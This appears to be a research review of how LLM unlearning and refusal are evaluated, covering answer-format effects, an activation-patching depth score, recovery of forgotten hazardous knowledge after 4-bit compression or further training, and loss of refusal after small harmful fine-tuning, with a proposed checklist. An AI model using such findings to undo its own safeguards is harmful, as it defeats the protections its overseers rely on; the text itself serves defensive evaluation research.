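An apparent difference between two models can come from the test. An unlearned model may score near chance on multiple-choice questions but still give the answers in another format, and forgetting that looks complete may weaken when someone compresses the model or trains it further. Most studies of these problems used one model size, so they provide little evidence on whether larger models forget more durably. In tests of refusal, models from 2B to 14B parameters answered about 70–75% of harmful requests after a small amount of harmful fine-tuning.

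### Letters, full answers and written answers

There are at least three ways to score a four-choice question. The usual one shows the model the options and takes the letter with the highest probability. Another hides the options and compares the average log-probability per token of each answer's text,

$$\frac{1}{|a|}\log\Pr(a\mid q),$$

where $q$ is the question, $a$ an answer and $|a|$ its length in tokens. The third lets the model write an answer and checks whether it is right.

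*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that multiple-choice and written-answer tests can give different results for the same model. With a prompt designed to draw out forgotten biology answers, accuracy was 53.9% when the model chose a letter and 26.3% when it wrote out its answer. Part of that gap comes from guessing, which hardly helps with written answers if the model can't see the options. In that case, correcting for chance would give scores of 39% and 26%.

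The answer format can reverse a conclusion. Feng and colleagues compared Zephyr-7B with versions unlearned by RMU and NPO, measuring how often a short prompt could produce the right answer. Both methods lowered the success rate slightly when the right letter only had to rank above the other three, and a lot when it had to rank above every other token in the vocabulary. When the model had to write the answer out, RMU lowered the rate on biology and cybersecurity, but NPO tended to raise it above the original model's.

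Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, found a likely reason when they tested twelve methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. NPO pushed the scores of all four answer letters close to zero and left them nearly equal, while RMU kept the letters plausible but changed their order. On one question, both models picked the same wrong letter. When asked to write an answer instead, the NPO model repeated a fragment of text and the RMU model wrote a meaningless sentence.

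Fan and colleagues therefore added a score for written answers, in which a classifier judges whether the response implies the correct answer. RMU and NPO could have the same multiple-choice accuracy but very different written scores. Likewise, NPO did much worse than RMU on instruction following and written maths, even where their average scores on multiple-choice utility tests were similar. DPO, which trained the model to prefer refusals, stayed close to the original model on those written tests, an advantage that did not show up in MMLU scores.

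Their written test is only partly open, because the prompt still includes the four options and two examples of the required format. A model that writes nonsense gets the same score as one that has forgotten only the target facts. This could distort a comparison of sizes, since a 1B model may fail to follow the format even before unlearning. The gap between formats can also depend on size. For example, the larger GPT-2 models stopped answering questions but could still complete the biographies. Feng and colleagues recommend reporting results for every format side by side, which is especially useful when comparing sizes.

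### Tests that teach the model

A test can also add knowledge to the model. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's fictitious authors. The model's accuracy then improved on questions it hadn't seen, although knowing about one invented author shouldn't help with another. The questions presumably share patterns that make the right answers easier to guess.

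If an unlearned model scores higher after further training, some of the increase may therefore come from learning those patterns. Larger models might learn them faster and so seem to have kept more knowledge. Giving a retrained reference model the same training would show how much scores rise without any leftover knowledge.

Prompts raise the same concern. Feng and colleagues estimate that a 100-token prompt can carry about 1,500 bits, and that specifying the right answers to 55% of 1,300 four-choice questions takes about 1,430, so the answers could fit in the prompt. But researchers had built such prompts from fewer than ten questions, so the prompts are unlikely to contain all the other answers. More convincingly, a prompt prepared on a copy of Llama-3.2-1B that had memorised the test raised the ordinary model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%. The ordinary model had not undergone unlearning,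 so a similar rise in an unlearned model doesn't prove that the knowledge survived.

### The unlearning depth score

In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) look for knowledge that remains in a model's activations after unlearning. Their method needs the original model, the unlearned model and a retrained reference model. They give the original model a question with its correct answer, replace its activations at one layer with those of another model, and run the remaining layers. If the inserted activations still carry the fact, the original model can still predict the answer.

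The first stage takes the replacement from the retrained reference. The resulting drop in the answer's average log-probability, $\Delta^{\text{ref}}_l$, measures how much the original model knows at layer $l$ that the reference does not. The second stage repeats this with the unlearned model, which gives $\Delta^{\text{unl}}_l$. The unlearning depth score for one fact is

$$\text{UDS}=\frac{\sum_l \Delta^{\text{ref}}_l\,r_l}{\sum_l \Delta^{\text{ref}}_l},\qquad r_l=\min\!\left(1,\max\!\left(0,\frac{\Delta^{\text{unl}}_l}{\Delta^{\text{ref}}_l}\right)\right),$$

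summed over the layers where the first drop exceeds 0.05. Suppose the first stage gives drops of 0.5 and 1.5 at two layers and the second gives 0.1 and 0.9. The ratios are 0.2 and 0.6, and the score is (0.5 × 0.2 + 1.5 × 0.6) / 2 = 0.5. A score of 0 means that the fact is intact, and 1 means that it is as absent as in the retrained model.

Dorna and colleagues tested how well different measures distinguish models trained on the forget set from models that weren't. On Llama-3.2-1B, the score did better than 19 other measures. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.971 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.891 for extraction strength. The score also identified models that had mostly learned to withhold answers. One model trained to reply "I don't know" scored 0.624 on yes-or-no questions but at most 0.05 on every other type, such as names and book titles.

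Lee and colleagues checked the score at three sizes, using models trained without part of the forget set:

| Share of forget set missing from training | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.000 |
| 10% | 0.153 | 0.151 | 0.101 |
| 50% | 0.496 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| All (the reference itself) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In the table, the same missing data gives a score of 0.153 in the 1B model but only 0.101 in the 8B model. Lee and colleagues think this is because a larger model has more capacity, so leaving out a little data changes its activations less, but they didn't test this. Another possibility is that the score is more accurate for the 8B model, since a model missing 10% of the facts should ideally score 0.10.

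Suppose that missing facts have an average score $u$ and facts the model did see have an average score $s$, with the same values in the 10% and 50% rows. Then the 10% score is $0.1u+0.9s$ and the 50% score is $0.5u+0.5s$. Solving these gives $u=0.92$ and $s=0.07$ for the 1B model, and $u=0.90$ and $s=0.01$ for the 8B model. Under this assumption, missing facts score almost the same at both sizes. Most of the difference between the models comes from facts they did see, for which the 1B model shows a small false loss.

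A difference of 0.05 between a 1B and an 8B model may not reflect any difference in forgetting. The suggested cut-off of 0.77 for calling a model erased comes only from the 1B models. Training a reference model at each size, without half the forget set, would give a better calibration.

If no retrained model exists, the second stage alone ranks methods in almost the same order (rank correlation 0.994). However, it has no common scale, so researchers can't use it to tell whether a 1B model forgot more than an 8B one. The score also can't exceed 1, so a badly damaged model can look perfectly unlearned. Researchers therefore need to report utility alongside the score.

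### Compression to 4 bits

People often compress open models to save memory. Four-bit compression rounds each weight to one of 16 levels, which could undo small changes made by unlearning. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) tested this on two 8B models. The table shows the change in forget accuracy after compression, in percentage points. Positive numbers mean that accuracy came back.

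| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, biology | Chemistry | Cyber | Qwen3-8B, biology | Chemistry | Cyber |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gradient ascent | +5.0 | −2.0 | +1.3 | 0.0 | +5.7 | +1.7 |
| Gradient ascent on three layers | +2.7 | −0.3 | +0.7 | −1.3 | +0.3 | +3.7 |
| NPO | −2.0 | −2.7 | +0.3 | +3.7 | 0.0 | +3.3 |
| SimNPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.7 | 0.0 | +3.7 | +13.3 |
| SimNPO with projection | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.3 | 0.0 | +11.0 |
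| MANSU | −4.0 | −2.7 | −1.0 | −3.6 | −3.3 | −3.3 |

The clearest reversal was with SimNPO on Qwen, where the share of cybersecurity knowledge removed fell from 93% to 47% after compression. SimNPO's result hardly changed on Llama, but Llama's MMLU score had already fallen from 60.3% to 19.5%. A model that damaged has little ability left for compression to restore, so this contrast doesn't show that forgetting is more durable in Llama.

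Many of the smaller changes could be noise. Most scores are multiples of 1/300, which suggests that each was measured on 300 questions, and at that size a single score has a sampling error of 2.5 to 3 points. The entry for Qwen on cybersecurity questions after gradient ascent is also uncertain because the main results give a rise of 1.7 points and the appendix gives 23.3.

Sadhu and colleagues argue that ordinary unlearning changes each weight too little to survive rounding. Under gradient ascent, the typical change was several hundred times smaller than the smallest gap between rounding levels. But after rounding, Llama's biology score rose only from 26.0% to 31.0%, well below its original 76.3%, so rounding did not erase all the changes. A tiny change can still move a weight to another level if the weight was already close to the boundary. With billions of weights, this probably happens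 often enough to preserve much of the effect.

Sadhu and colleagues' own method, MANSU, changes only the layers that contribute most to the forgotten answers, and enlarges small changes so that they survive rounding. With MANSU, accuracy fell further after compression in all six tests. Compression may lower any model's accuracy, though, and they didn't compress the original models for comparison. When Llama was tested on the biology questions, NPO did nearly as well as MANSU, with 42.3% after compression and 56.3% on MMLU, compared with 39.0% and 57.3% for MANSU.

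Tests on six models between 1B and 4B parameters don't establish an effect of size. NPO and SimNPO lowered Llama-3.2-3B's biology score by less than 4 points, so the score had almost no room to recover. The runs on the 8B Llama used stronger settings.

What the model has to forget may matter more. Fan and colleagues found that compression changed WMDP accuracy by at most one point for both NPO and RMU. But on the Harry Potter books in MUSE, compression raised the NPO model's score on forgotten content from 2.1 to 30.3. The RMU model's score fell from 24.4 to 8.2, but its score on retained content also fell, from 59.6 to 25.8, so this doesn't look like better forgetting.

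### Further training after unlearning

Further training often undoes forgetting. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment in which brief training on material outside the forget set brought an RMU-unlearned Zephyr-7B almost back to its original biology score. In their own tests, accuracy recovered when scored by answer letter, but didn't recover in the same way when scored by the probability of the full answer, particularly after NPO.

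Fan and colleagues found that training on related material restored more knowledge than training on unrelated tasks. Among methods not designed to resist later training, NPO and similar methods held up better against related material, while RMU held up better than NPO against unrelated tasks when accuracy was measured by letter. Most methods that were designed to resist later training improved durability. The researchers tested all twelve methods on one 8B model, so we don't know whether the ranking or the amount of knowledge recovered changes with size.

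### Refusal after later fine-tuning

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, fine-tuned instruction-tuned models on a very small set of harmful examples, using either ordinary LoRA or their defence. The defence finds the directions in a model's activations that are associated with refusal and penalises changes to the activations along those directions during training.

The table averages the results over three sets of harmful requests. The last two columns show the share of responses that received the highest or nearly the highest harmfulness rating.

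| Model | Harmful compliance, LoRA | With defence | Rated most harmful, LoRA | With defence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-2-2B | 73.6% | 3.5% | 63.8% | 19.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.0% | 2.1% | 70.0% | 29.0% |
| Qwen-14B | 72.2% | 1.4% | 68.2% | 24.3% |

Scale alone didn't prevent the loss of refusal. The 14B Qwen model complied only 3 points less often than the 7B one, and Gemma-2-9B, at 70.2%, complied only about 3 points less often than Gemma-2-2B. The test may have been too severe to reveal a difference between sizes. Asif and Amiri give no rates from before fine-tuning for the three models in the table, so we can't calculate exactly how much refusal each lost.

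It is unclear how much refusal the defence preserves, because two measures give very different results. The defended models were measured as almost never complying with harmful requests, but 20–29% of their responses still received a top harmfulness rating. These results can't both be accurate if a response with that rating counts as compliance. As in other refusal tests, the results depend on the judge, so a person should read these responses. The study also didn't test for over-refusal, so the defended models may refuse more harmless requests.

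The defence lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 9 to 10 points compared with LoRA at all three sizes. A separate experiment on Llama-3.1-8B gives better evidence that the penalty itself helps. Harmful compliance fell from 41% without the penalty to 12% at a moderate setting and 7% at the strongest, while average utility fell from 78.1% to 77.2% and 74.9%.

Harmless fine-tuning also weakened refusal. After LoRA training on school maths, Gemma-2-2B complied with an average of 42% of harmful requests and Llama-3.1-8B with 36%. With the defence, these rates were 6% and 4%, and maths accuracy was 2 to 4 percentage points lower than with LoRA. The smaller model did worse, but the two models come from different families, so size may not explain the difference.

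### A minimal set of checks

These checks would catch most of the problems above. The fine-tuning checks need only harmless data.

| Check at every size | What failure looks like |
|---|---|
| Run every test on the original model first | It already scores near the floor, so a low score after unlearning shows little |
| Score the forget set by letter, by the probability of the full answer and by written answers without options | The removed share is high in one format and much lower in another, or the written answers are nonsense |
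| Compress both the original and unlearned models to 4 bits and repeat the forget and utility tests | The forget score rises after compression; if forget and utility scores both fall, the model may just be damaged |
| Measure the depth score if a retrained reference exists | Answers look forgotten but the score is near 0, or the score is near 1 and utility has collapsed |
| Fine-tune the unlearned and retrained models on the same harmless task | The forget score rises more in the unlearned model than in the retrained one |
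| Measure harmful compliance and over-refusal before and after harmless fine-tuning | Harmful compliance rises, or stays low only because over-refusal has risen |

The questions, compression format, judge and fine-tuning data should be the same at every size, but the learning rate for the harmless task needs tuning for each model. It is fairer to train the models until they have all made similar progress on that task, and then compare how much forgetting or refusal remains.
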